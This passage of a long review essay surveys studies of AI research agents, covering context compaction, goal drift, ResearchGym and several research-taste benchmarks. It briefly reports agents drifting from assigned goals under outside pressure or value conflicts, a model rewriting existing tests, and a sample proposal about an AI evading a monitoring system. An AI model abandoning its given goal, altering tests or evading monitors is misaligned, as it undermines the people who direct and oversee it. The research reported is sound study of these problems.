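The most obvious problem is that the agent loses facts when its history is compacted into a summary, such as why it ruled out a method. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, forced agents to compact their histories at different points in long tasks and examined the summaries. In one benchmark, agents have to rebuild a program from scratch and get three rules against cheating at the start. On average, about one rule was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth, although the summarizing prompt included an instruction to keep constraints.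 Later summaries drew on earlier ones, so a lost rule rarely came back.

On average, GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 of the three rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. In a separate set of real coding sessions, summaries omitted 36% of users' instructions about how to work but only 6% of their descriptions of what to build.

Yet compaction hardly affected the newer models' scores. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce published machine-learning papers, GPT-5.4 did no worse after 16 or more compactions. Salle and colleagues explain that the agent can recover most of what it needs by rereading its files, because the task's goal never changes and the work stays on disk. Lost context is harder to recover in open-ended research, where the reasons for choosing one direction over another often exist only in the agent's context. When the team deleted the model's reasoning before each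 compaction, GPT-5.4's PaperBench score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, but Opus 4.6's score did not fall.

*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) measured the loss more directly. After a model compressed 2,000 facts about drugs into a summary one thirty-seventh as long, it could answer only 8 of 20 questions about them and admitted that it didn't know the other 12 answers. An agent that knows what it has forgotten can look it up again, but in a research project nobody asks it about the option it forgot to consider, so it may not notice the gap.

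A larger context window would avoid some of this loss, but models also perform worse with long contexts. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same tasks, either each in a fresh session or up to 40 in a row in a single session. On coding tasks, when the single session kept up to 900,000 tokens (word fragments) of history, every model did worse than in fresh sessions. GPT-5.4 lost 4.3 percentage points, Opus 4.6 lost 7.1 and DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 15.1. With a 200,000-token window and regular compaction, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 each lost less than one point.

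The change in the models' behavior is more relevant to research taste than these scores are. In the long coding sessions with the smaller window, the models inspected 24–32% fewer files and started editing sooner. They also reused old work without checking it. In one sequence of office tasks, an agent wrote a script that stopped after 130 contacts, and that limit carried over to later tasks. Across the three models, runs with such fixed limits succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had retrieved everything.

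Critics describe less exploration, earlier commitment and unchecked assumptions as poor research taste. Here, the models that showed these behaviors had explored more when given the same tasks in a fresh session, so the history must have caused the difference. This is probably the best evidence for the long-task view. The effect was not always harmful. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 skipped files they already knew and lost almost no accuracy, while DeepSeek v4 Pro made broad edits too early and rewrote existing tests.

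Froger and colleagues also showed that training can reduce the problem. They trained one version of a small model on office tasks one at a time and another on office tasks in long sessions, then tested both on coding tasks that neither had trained on. The first version did 21.9 points worse in long sessions than in fresh ones, and the second only 6 points worse. Handling a long history is thus a partly separate skill, and a model can improve at it without learning anything about research.

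Earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived, a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were no less affected. In a research project, an agent that runs one experiment carelessly could become more careless in the next.

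Earlier errors had little effect on models that reason before they answer. Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on stayed accurate at turn 100 even when all the earlier answers were wrong. They apparently didn't use those answers, which is sensible when adding numbers but impossible in research, where the next experiment depends on the last.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested reasoning models on harder problems with a failed solution in the context. On 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, one failed attempt cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, from 52% to 19%. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 88% to 82%. Telling models that the attempt was wrong did not remove the effect. In a number puzzle where the researchers could measure similarity, new solutions had much the same structure as the failed one. This effect could explain why an agent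 keeps trying variants of a bad idea, but GPT-5's small drop suggests that it is a minor cause in the strongest models.

Removing mistakes from an agent's history can make its later work worse. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents after they had saved a wrong value and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue the work. Adding a note that pointed out the mistake and gave the right value raised the share of remaining items the new agent got right from 51% to 66%. Rewriting the history as if the agent had saved the right value lowered that share from 50% to 44%. A research summary could do similar damage if it listed an earlier result as reproduced when the code still contained a bug.

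Goal drift, in which an agent gradually stops pursuing the goal it was given, could change the direction of a project even if the agent forgot nothing. An agent asked to find out why a method works might end up tuning the method for a higher score. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested for goal drift with a stock-trading simulation from Arike and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025). The agents had to maximize profit while messages urged them to favor companies with low emissions. GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, but the newer models hardly drifted in 30 steps.

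Several of the newer models did drift when they took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already gone off course. In a version where the goal changed from cutting emissions to making a profit, most of them recognized the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but they didn't sell the shares bought for the old goal. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered in the longest version. A research agent behaves similarly when it admits its approach is weak but continues with it anyway. But the drift began with a weaker model, so the experiment doesn't show that a strong agent would start to drift on its own. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) also links drift to accumulated context, along with two factors that don't depend on length: outside pressure and conflicts with the model's own values.

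### ResearchGym

These experiments mostly study one mechanism at a time on tasks that involve little research. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested agents on whole research projects. They took five papers that leading conferences highlighted in 2025, on subjects such as reinforcement learning and matching images to text. They removed each paper's new method but kept the data, the older methods it had been compared with, and the scoring code, which they used to score the agent's results. The agent had to invent a method that beat the older ones. The five projects contained 39 sub-tasks, usually different datasets or settings.

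An agent based on GPT-5 tried each project three times, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt. It beat the best older method on the main sub-task in 1 of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. In the one successful run, on a project about explaining predictions from time series, the agent scored 0.589 on the main measure, against 0.463 for the method in the original paper.

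Results usually stopped improving after about nine hours. Giving the best run of each project another 12 hours and $10 didn't help, and the agent spent much of the extra time on retries. Garikaparthi and colleagues think the plateau is consistent with the agent losing track of its work as its context fills, but it is equally consistent with the agent running out of good ideas.

The researchers read the logs of more than 35 runs and listed seven recurring failures, which they call long-horizon failure modes. Three fit that description well. The agents managed their time and computing resources badly, lost track of parallel experiments, and made more mistakes as their contexts filled up. In one run with Claude Code, a training job crashed and its log stopped changing. The agent checked the log at least six times that evening and noticed that its timestamp was stuck, but decided the output was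 probably delayed and kept waiting.

The other four failures could happen in an afternoon:

- The agents trusted weak hypotheses without basic checks.
- They adjusted settings when the whole approach needed changing.
- They changed several things at once, so they couldn't tell what had helped.
- They stayed with the first approach that ran.

All four are failures of experimental taste. Garikaparthi and colleagues observed them in long runs but didn't test whether the same agent avoids them in short ones, so calling them long-horizon failures assumes that the length of the run contributed to them.

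The agents' ideas also varied much less than their results. On the project about learning new tasks without forgetting old ones, the average accuracy over three runs was 31%, and the best run reached 80%. Random errors in long runs could easily cause such a spread, but they would not lead every run to the same idea. In more than 20 runs on this project, every agent proposed the same basic method, which made a small addition to the network and penalized changes to whatever had mattered in earlier tasks. An overfull context is also an unlikely cause, because the agents often settled on an approach early, influenced by the older methods in the code they received.

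GPT-5 is now an old model, with a METR horizon of little more than two hours, so it is unlikely to complete projects of this size reliably. The researchers also tried Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.2-Codex in Codex, with twice the time and money of a standard run. These agents completed 43% and 63% of the sub-tasks respectively, but the researchers saw similar bottlenecks.

### Why do some errors survive?

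If agents failed at long projects only because errors accumulate, their failures should vary. Some runs would end in broken code, others in lost files or a paper that contradicts itself, and a poor choice of direction would be only one problem among many. Some ResearchGym runs fit this pattern, but the agents in the shadow evaluations kept their engineering in good order for six days while pursuing weak ideas.

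Supporters of the long-task view can answer that some errors are much easier to catch than others. Broken code produces an error message, but a badly designed experiment runs smoothly and returns a number. Suppose an agent makes 20 coding errors and 4 research design errors in a project. If it catches 95% of the coding errors and 25% of the design errors, one coding error and three design errors remain. The finished project will look like competent work in a poor direction, even though the agent made five times as many coding errors as design errors.

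This is a good answer, but it gives up much of the original claim. The agent fails because it can't recognize a badly designed experiment, and recognizing one is part of research taste. The same problem affects the arithmetic at the start, where the success rate rises from 37% to 90% only because the agent catches nine in ten of its errors. In research, catching an error often means recognizing that a result doesn't support the conclusion. Length still matters, because a longer project gives the agent more chances to make such errors, but better judgment would prevent many of the failures even if memory didn't improve.

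### What a very long proof can show

Some very long projects succeed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

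Without such checks, a model that made only one error per million lines would have about a 1 in 24 million chance of getting all 17 million lines right. Lean rejects a faulty step, so the model can try again until the step is correct. The proof shows that length alone does not make models fail, since they can contribute to an enormous piece of work when the goal is exact and a program catches the errors.

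It is weaker evidence of how long a single agent can stay coherent, because a mathematician can divide a proof into smaller results and prove many of them separately, and METR doesn't count a collection of separable problems as one long task. The line count also overstates the size of the job, since a version posted five days later needed only 76,000 lines. And one success doesn't show how often similar attempts fail.

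The proof is also weak evidence about research taste. The problem was already famous, so Claude didn't have to decide whether it was worth solving. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Only an attempt without Alpöge could show whether Claude needed that guidance. Machine-learning research also has no equivalent of Lean for its most important decisions. A program can check whether an experiment ran correctly, but not whether the hypothesis was worth testing.

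## The view that research taste is itself a long-horizon ability

On a third view, poor research taste and weakness at long tasks are partly the same problem. A research direction is good because of what it leads to later, so choosing one means forecasting the results of work that nobody has done yet. An agent that forecasts badly will choose poor directions, which is both a failure of taste and a weakness at long tasks.

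An Anthropic Fellow's essay, *Reinforcement Learning, Agency and Taste*, defines taste as "the ability to judge whether long-running, uncertain projects will succeed". It argues that models lag in this ability because training rarely lets them choose a direction and then learn from the result. People have a similar problem. Olah (2021) notes in *Research Taste Exercises* that testing a research idea often takes months, so researchers get feedback on their taste only a few times a year.

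The early results of a direction can also mislead. *Learning What to Investigate Next* (Samanta, Efroni et al., 2026) notes that a failed experiment may be valuable because it rules out an important hypothesis, while a promising start may lead to a dead end. The Opus agents in the shadow evaluations judged directions by their first results. The same model did much better when a benchmark quickly scored each attempt, as one would expect if its weakness is forecasting.

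### Two meanings of "long"

A decision between two directions can be long-horizon because the agent has already done a lot of work, or because it will take a lot more work to get the evidence that shows which direction is better. Evidence delay is the amount of that further work.

An agent that chooses between two research designs on the first morning has almost no history to keep track of, but it may need days to find out whether it chose well. If the same agent has to decide which log file to open on the fifth day, it has a long history to keep track of, but it will know within seconds whether it picked the right file.

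The two problems need different remedies. If accumulated work makes an agent's decisions worse, a fresh copy with good notes should decide better. But the fresh copy will do just as badly if the problem is evidence delay, because the missing information isn't in the notes. The early mistakes in the shadow evaluations fit evidence delay better, although the agents had already done a lot of work by then.

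### How Taste-Bench turns old runs into questions

In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) define taste as the ability to make good long-horizon decisions, so the third view is part of their definition. They tested the effect of evidence delay with a benchmark called Taste-Bench. Anthropic's similarly named benchmark, described in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), has models compare research proposals instead.

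Their questions come from decision forks, points in a run where two directions are open and one leads to a better outcome. They searched two collections of finished runs for such forks:

- 2,677 coding runs by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 agents on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks from real software projects
- 1,132 machine-learning runs that METR had published, by older agents such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4

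Some forks come from parallel attempts at the same task, one successful and one not. GPT-5.6 Sol read both attempts in full and looked for the decision that separated them. In one task, agents had to repair a language model with damaged word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word. One agent retrained the damaged embeddings and reduced the model's error score to 7.4. Another tried multiplying them all by various constants and reduced it only to 10.1.

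The other forks come from detours, in which a single agent tried one direction, failed, and then succeeded with another. In one case, an agent had found most of a formula to fit a table of numbers. It tried a multiple of one variable for the missing part, which failed, and later found that the cosine of that variable fitted almost perfectly. The question is whether another model would have chosen the cosine before seeing the failure.

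For each fork, the tested model gets the task, the record of the run up to the fork (the prefix) and a short, neutral description of each direction. It sees nothing that happened afterwards. A model with good taste should pick the direction with the higher expected outcome, E[*U* | *h*, *c*ᵢ], where *h* is the prefix, *c*ᵢ is one of the two directions and *U* scores the result. Nobody can observe this expectation directly, so the benchmark uses the direction that did better in the recorded runs as the correct answer:

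*y* = argmax *U*(*E*ᵢ), for *i* = 1, 2,

where *E*ᵢ is the evidence from the work that followed direction *i*, such as test results.

Pan and colleagues then filtered the questions twice. First, four other models tried to answer each question from the two descriptions alone, and Pan and colleagues dropped it as trivial if all four were right. The same four models then read the complete record, including the outcomes, and the question stayed only if all of them agreed with its answer. Of 4,657 possible forks, 1,809 met GPT-5.6 Sol's criteria, 729 of those passed the first filter, and 502 passed both. Only 112 of the 502 concern research.

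Models often favor whichever option comes first, so each model answered every question twice, once with the options in each order. It got credit only if it was right both times. A model that guesses at random each time would score 25%.

### Accuracy falls as evidence delay grows

GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of the 14 models, averaging 59.7% over the two fields, and GPT-5.5 averaged 59.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored highest on the research questions, with 64.3%. GPT-6 Astra was not among the models.

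Pan and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 estimate each fork's evidence delay, which they call "time horizon" (unrelated to METR's measure of the same name). Accuracy fell steeply as the estimated delay grew.

| When the better direction becomes clear | All questions | Research questions | Mean accuracy of 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact is already in the prefix | 158 | 17 | 62.3% |
| Several hints in the prefix are enough | 219 | 46 | 42.9% |
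| After the next observation | 56 | 16 | 31.5% |
| After a local check or more work | 69 | 33 | 21.0% |

The mix of questions explains little of this fall. Coding questions that came from detours were the hardest type, with a mean accuracy of 35.9%, and they make up a slightly larger share of the last row than of the first. But if accuracy depended only on a question's field and whether it came from a detour, it would have fallen by about four points between those rows instead of 41.

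A more serious problem is that GPT-5.5 had the correct answer when it estimated the delay. It may have identified decisive facts in the prefix mainly when the answer was easy to justify, and those questions would probably be easy for other models too. The delay estimate would then partly measure difficulty, which would make the fall in accuracy less surprising.

Even if the estimates are right, evidence delay doesn't explain most of the mistakes. About two thirds of the models' errors were at forks where, according to GPT-5.5, the prefix contained enough information to choose well. The error rate was lower at these forks than at the others, but there were many more of them. These errors are poor judgment in the ordinary sense, because the models failed to use information they already had.

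The research questions also don't fit the pattern well. They have longer delays than the coding questions, so if accuracy depended only on delay, the models would average about 38% on research and 47% on coding. The models actually averaged 51% on research and 43% on coding. The research forks were easier for some other reason, perhaps because weaker agents had produced them and made more obvious mistakes.

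More reasoning did not help much overall. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest changed GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by −0.2 points and the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna's by +2.2, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. Both models reasoned longest about the forks with the longest delays. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that the deciding evidence appears only later. But with more reasoning, Luna did improve on the research questions, from 43.8% to 54.5%, a gain of 12 questions.

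### Were the late forks predictable at all?

If nobody could know the better direction at the fork, a wrong answer would not be evidence of poor taste. People's answers would help settle whether anyone could, and Pan and colleagues collected some. Two reviewers each looked at 100 questions, 70 from the benchmark and 30 that the filters had removed. They first chose a direction and then, after seeing what had happened, said which one had been better.

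The paper reports only the answers the reviewers gave after seeing the outcomes. In 172 of the 200 cases, the reviewer named a better direction, and 170 of these choices matched the benchmark's answer. This agreement shows that the benchmark's answers fit the record, but not that a good engineer could have predicted them. The choices the reviewers made before seeing the outcomes, sorted by evidence delay, would provide a human baseline for the models' 21%.

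A model that guesses afresh in each order would score about 25%, while one that keeps its guess when the options are swapped would score about 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol gave different answers in the two orders on only 11% of all questions, yet it was right both times on just 15 of the 69 forks with the longest delay (22%). If its answers changed about as often on those forks as elsewhere, it chose the worse direction both times on about 47 of them, three times as often as it chose the better one both times.

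Unpredictable outcomes alone would not produce so many consistent errors. The models evidently tended to choose directions that had failed, and the way the benchmark selects forks could explain this even if those choices were sensible. Suppose direction A works 70% of the time and direction B 40%, and a sensible agent tries A first. If A works, the agent takes no detour, so the benchmark gets no question from it. If A fails and B then works, the fork can enter the benchmark with B as the correct answer. A model that always chose the direction more likely to work would get every such question wrong.

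GPT-5.6 Sol had instructions to reject a detour if a competent engineer could not have thought of the better direction beforehand. This helps, but an engineer who could have thought of the better direction might still have had no good reason to prefer it to the one the agent took.

The filter for trivial questions, which removed 1,080 of the 1,809 forks that had met the criteria, may also favor surprising answers. Before this step, the four filtering models picked the better direction on parallel coding forks between 76% and 86% of the time from the descriptions alone. Experienced researchers also know which kinds of approach usually work, and this knowledge is part of taste. The best model's 59.7% is therefore useful for comparing models, but it doesn't estimate how often the model would choose well in an ordinary project.

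### One outcome is a noisy answer

Parallel attempts avoid some of this selection, because they don't depend on what one agent tried first. But with one outcome for each direction, the worse direction can still appear better by luck. With the same success rates of 70% and 40%, A succeeds and B fails in 42% of pairs, while B succeeds and A fails in 12%. Pairs with equal outcomes don't become questions. B would be the official answer in 12 of every 54 questions, so a model with perfect taste would score only 78%. If the success rates were 60% and 50%, it would score 60%.

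Luck plays a large part in coding runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) gave agents the same programming tasks ten times each. They estimate that one agent would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times, so its results would vary on more than a third of the tasks. The results of Devstral-2, a stronger model, would vary on 27%. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text, so by the time they reach a decision point, they may already differ in other ways that affect the outcome.

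Pan and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by requiring GPT-5.6 Sol to quote later evidence that linked the decision to the result, and to reject forks where a crash or luck explained the difference. But the model had only one run in each direction to judge from.

Running each direction many times from the same point would be a better way to find the answer. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for training coding agents that includes much of what this requires. The method restores a run to a chosen decision, has the agent take a different action, and lets it finish the task. It uses only one alternative run per decision, but the software could run more. If one direction succeeds 70% of the time and the other 40%, 20 runs of each would identify the better one more than 95% of the time. This is practical for short coding tasks. For a research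 decision where each run takes three days of computing, the 40 runs would take 120 days.

### How much of this concerns research?

The forks in Taste-Bench provide little evidence about decisions that take days to prove right or wrong. GPT-5.5 originally sorted the 502 forks into five levels of delay, and only 13 needed substantial later work. Pan and colleagues merged these 13 with 56 that needed only a quick check, such as running one test or a short script, so most of the "long" delays are a matter of minutes.

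The research questions are also a narrow sample. The 48 from parallel attempts come from eight tasks, so one unusual task could noticeably change the result. The agents worked toward a score on a problem that someone else had chosen, so the questions test experimental taste but not problem choice. Choosing between a multiple and a cosine takes judgment, but an agent that picks the wrong one loses little and can soon try the other.

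Anthropic ran a similar test on its own researchers' work, using 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive direction. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point, and each proposed a next step in its own words. Another Claude that knew how the session had ended then compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. It judged Claude Opus 4.5's proposal better 51% of the time, and that of Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, better 64% of the time.

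These were real investigations, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, and the models were not limited to two prepared options. But Anthropic picked moments when the human choice had turned out badly, so the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than the researchers. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative because every model faced the same moments. It suggests this kind of judgment is improving quickly, at least for decisions within a single working session.

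### Is this a separate ability?

Judgment at forks, as measured by Taste-Bench, appears to be related to general coding ability but not identical to it. Pan and colleagues compared 11 models' Taste-Bench scores with their results on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing bugs in real software, and found a correlation of 0.63. The four best models on SWE-bench Verified were within 4 points of each other on that test but almost 11 points apart on Taste-Bench.

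With only 11 models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.04 to 0.89, so the two abilities could be almost unrelated or closely related. Fixing a single bug is also a poor measure of how well a model handles long tasks. Comparing taste with METR's time horizons would better show whether taste improves as models get better at long tasks.

### Training a model to choose better

Pan and colleagues next trained a small model, Qwen3.6-27B, on the coding questions. They gave a copy of the model the correct answer to each question and had it write out reasoning that led to that answer, then trained the model to reproduce the reasoning without being given the answer. Its accuracy on questions from tasks it had not trained on rose from 30.0% to 47.9%, slightly above Claude Opus 5's.

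The model's memory and context window stayed the same, so judgment at forks can improve without better long-horizon coherence. But the training result provides little evidence about foresight, because in 81% of the coding questions the prefix already contained enough information. The student may also have learned patterns specific to the benchmark. The training and test questions came from the same 11 software projects and the same selection process, so a student that learned to avoid the obvious option could have improved on both. It trained on only about 150 questions at a time, for around two hours, which makes it more plausible that it learned a simple rule like this. Testing it on forks from a different source would show how general the improvement is.

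Samanta and colleagues trained foresight more directly. In their system, one model reads a selected record of the project and writes a work order for the next investigation. A fresh agent carries it out and saves the results, and both start the next round with an empty context window. Samanta and colleagues train only the first model. It learns to forecast how much further the project's score will rise, and it uses this forecast to learn which decisions helped several investigations later.

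This training improved the final results in all four test areas, including finding physical laws and designing small neural networks. Practice at forecasting in some areas also helped in others. Separating deciding from doing had already improved results before any training, as the long-task view would predict. Both kinds of length therefore seem to matter, and a research agent can improve on each separately. But in every project the agent could check a numerical score as it worked, and the shadow evaluations had no such score.

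### Advice from earlier runs

Pan and colleagues also tested whether better choices lead to more finished tasks. They gave advice to a coding agent based on the original Qwen3.6-27B on 41 tasks that contained 98 known forks. For each fork, a note described the situation, one direction to avoid and one to take. The agent completed 14.6% of the tasks without advice and 39.0% with correct advice at every fork. With advice from the trained student, which had picked the better direction at 77 of the 98 forks, it completed 33.7%.

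The agent's coding ability was the same in all three conditions, so the advice made the difference. But the advice did more than improve the agent's judgment, because the notes came from earlier attempts at exactly the same tasks. The direction they recommended was often part of a working solution, and an agent needs little taste to follow such a note. For example, one note's advice was to replace a test for the name of one security device with a test that would work for any device.

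The student's advice has a subtler form of this problem. For each fork, the student received two options, one of which had already worked, though it didn't know which. It also didn't have to notice that there was a decision to make. An adviser on a new project would have to find the important decisions and think of good options, which may be the harder part of research taste.

The notes came with an instruction to run tests and fix any failures before submitting, which could have raised the success rate by itself. Pan and colleagues report no run with this instruction alone, and none with notes that recommended a direction at random. Either run would show how much of the gain came from choosing well. Even with correct advice, the agent failed on 61% of the tasks, so it had problems other than poor choices at the known forks. The agent was a small model with reasoning turned off and a limit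 of 75 steps.

### The missing comparison by length of work

Taste-Bench could also help test the other meaning of "long". If accumulated work damages judgment, accuracy should fall as the prefix grows, even among forks with the same evidence delay. Pan and colleagues report median prefix lengths of 30 to 56 steps, depending on the type of question, but don't report accuracy by length. They have released the questions and every model's answers, so other researchers could calculate accuracy by length.

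There is reason to expect input length to affect Taste-Bench results. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that three models became less accurate at choosing from fixed options as the input grew from about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, and that they used evidence in the middle least. Taste-Bench allows up to 65,536 tokens per question. The models tested on it might therefore fail to use a decisive fact halfway through a long prefix, which could be one reason they missed more than a third of the questions where a decisive fact was available.

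Comparing long and short prefixes could still mislead, because forks late in a run may differ from early ones in other ways. A better test would present the same fork twice, once with the full prefix and once with a short, accurate summary. If the models chose better with the summary, the length of the record would be the problem. If they chose equally badly, the cause would more likely be evidence delay or poor judgment.

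Even this would test only how well a model reads a long record of another agent's work. Mittal found that the number of dependent steps an agent takes matters more than the amount of text in its context. Putting all the operations into a single prompt lowered success overall but did not make it fall faster as the number of steps grew, whereas limiting the context did. A model that only reads about 50 steps has made none of the mistakes that an agent carries forward from its own earlier work.

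## How models judge research ideas when no long project is involved

If agents choose weak research directions only because long projects impair their judgment, the same models should choose well when they make a single decision outside a long project. Researchers can test this by asking a model to compare two short proposals or write one. The model then has no code to debug, no earlier results to keep track of, and much less to read than in Taste-Bench, which gives it the record of a whole run up to the decision.

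A proposal for a four-month project has no results yet, so it is hard to know whether a model has judged it correctly. Most researchers therefore compare the model's choices with experts' preferences or with the papers that people later published. A model that scores badly may lack taste, or the comparison may be a poor measure of taste.

### Choosing between two proposals

TASTE, Anthropic's benchmark from August 2026, relies on experts' preferences. Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for four-month AI safety fellowships. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred a question that might have motivated each one, and the team added some questions of its own. The same model, run in a scaffold, then wrote 135 new proposals to answer 45 of these questions. One of the new proposals was to measure whether noticing a monitoring system's side effects, such as delays, helps an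 AI evade the system.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. Four of them scored the three proposals for each question, first alone and then after discussing them with a partner.

Before discussion, when two researchers each preferred one proposal to another, they picked the same one 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Discussion didn't improve agreement overall, which was 49% afterwards. But when the researcher whose preference was being tested felt strongly confident, agreement rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after. The team only compared researchers who had not talked to each other, so discussion partners persuading each other would not have raised the figure. Each of these two figures comes from fewer than 80 comparisons, so the rise could be due to chance.

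Larger differences in score raised agreement more, to about 80% when a confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. The benchmark uses only such pairs and includes each proposal at most ten times, which leaves 92 pairs from 50 proposals. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers agree with its answers 77% of the time. The estimate ranges from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs are dropped to meet the ten-pair limit.

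The 19 models scored between 41% and 60%, and guessing would score 50%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 60% at maximum reasoning effort, but scored 48% at low effort. General ability didn't seem to matter much. Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, although Baig and colleagues note that both are among the best models on general tests of agents. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, scored 56%.

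With only 92 pairs, luck moves a guesser's score by about five points in either direction. The best of 19 independent guessers would score about 60% on average, so Fable 5's top score alone is not evidence of taste. Its improvement with effort is slightly better evidence. Fable 5 also gained 12 points, or only about 11 pairs, when it scored each proposal separately.

When Fable 5 could see the questions, it was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, but on only 31% of the 18 pairs in which both answered the same question. Fifteen other models also scored below 50% on those 18 pairs. The models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question most directly, although their instructions warned against this. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models by 17 points on average. A research agent with an assigned question mostly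 chooses between answers to that question, so this bias could seriously harm a project. But the weakness is probably not a deep lack of judgment, since a small change to the prompt reduced it so much.

Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel and which was more important. The models' judgments of novelty correlated fairly well with the researchers' preferences (between 0.36 and 0.51) but hardly at all with the models' own preferences. The models tended to prefer the proposals they judged more important, and those judgments barely matched the researchers' preferences. The models can apparently identify new ideas but give novelty little weight when choosing between proposals.

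A model that gives novelty less weight than ten researchers do is not necessarily wrong. The researchers often weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently from one another, which caused 21% of the disagreements recorded in their discussions. In addition, 38 of the 92 answers reflected one researcher's preferences. The wording of the task also made a large difference. Opus 5 scored 51% when asked to predict a particular researcher's choice and 62% when asked for its own opinion.

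The gap between models and researchers is less certain than it looks from the headline figures of 60% and 77%, because four proposals appear in 40 of the pairs. On the other 52 pairs, Fable 5 scored 62% and researchers about 70%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Better designs than questions

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) had models write proposals instead of comparing them. The task in their benchmark, SnyderBench, is to propose a study of American politics with an important causal question and a design that could answer it. Hall and Myers gave 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, summaries of 22 papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political economist and Hall's former adviser. Each model made 15 attempts, and together they produced more than 260 usable proposals.

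AI models and PhD candidates in American politics compared these proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's papers, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly, and which study would teach people more about an important question if nobody knew the answer yet.

GPT-4's research designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Early models often just compared states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which can't separate the policy's effect from other differences between the states. Nearly all frontier models released since January 2026 have produced better designs than those in Snyder's published work. These newer models look for natural experiments, in which something close to chance determines who comes under a policy. But the graders still mostly preferred Snyder's research questions.

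The models wrote the question and the design in the same short proposal, so the length of the work can't explain why their designs were better than their questions. The result suggests that current models have good taste in experiments, at least on paper, but are weaker at choosing problems. The comparison of designs is somewhat unfair to Snyder, though, because many of his papers are decades old and standards for causal studies have risen since.

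The comparison of questions has a more serious problem, because the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that people may value a research question partly because a person came up with it, but blind grading should prevent this unless the graders could tell who had written what. Disagreement alone would have made each side win about half the time, so the models must have lost because many graders shared some preference, which may have come mainly from the AI graders.

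### Preferred ideas and ideas that work

Even when experts agree that an idea is good, it may fail when somebody tries it. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how well experts' ratings of ideas predict results. The ideas came from people and from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. The study randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying it out and writing a short paper. Other experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

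| Mean score out of 10 | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, before the project | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Overall, after the project | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Effectiveness, before the project | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Effectiveness, after the project | 4.1 | 4.8 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. The human ideas scored higher after the projects, but with only 43 projects, the difference was not statistically significant. On most measures, the scores before and after the project correlated only weakly.

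A model that perfectly predicted the experts' first ratings would have favored the AI ideas, but it would not have gotten better projects as a result. A model's score on TASTE, whether high or low, therefore doesn't prove how well it would choose projects. How the ideas were selected may also have contributed to the AI's early lead. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that the AI system drew its ideas from many samples, while each person contributed one. The system may simply have selected ideas that looked good on paper.

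### What people went on to publish

Judging ideas against published papers avoids relying on a few raters. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) let agents search the literature up to the end of 2025, then compared the agents' proposals with the papers people published in 2026. The study covered four areas, including code generation and automated research. Each agent had 20 steps to read and write, and six mostly small models produced more than 90,000 proposals.

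Zhong and colleagues first measured whether proposals drew on the same literature as the papers. For two reference lists *A* and *B*, the similarity is

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

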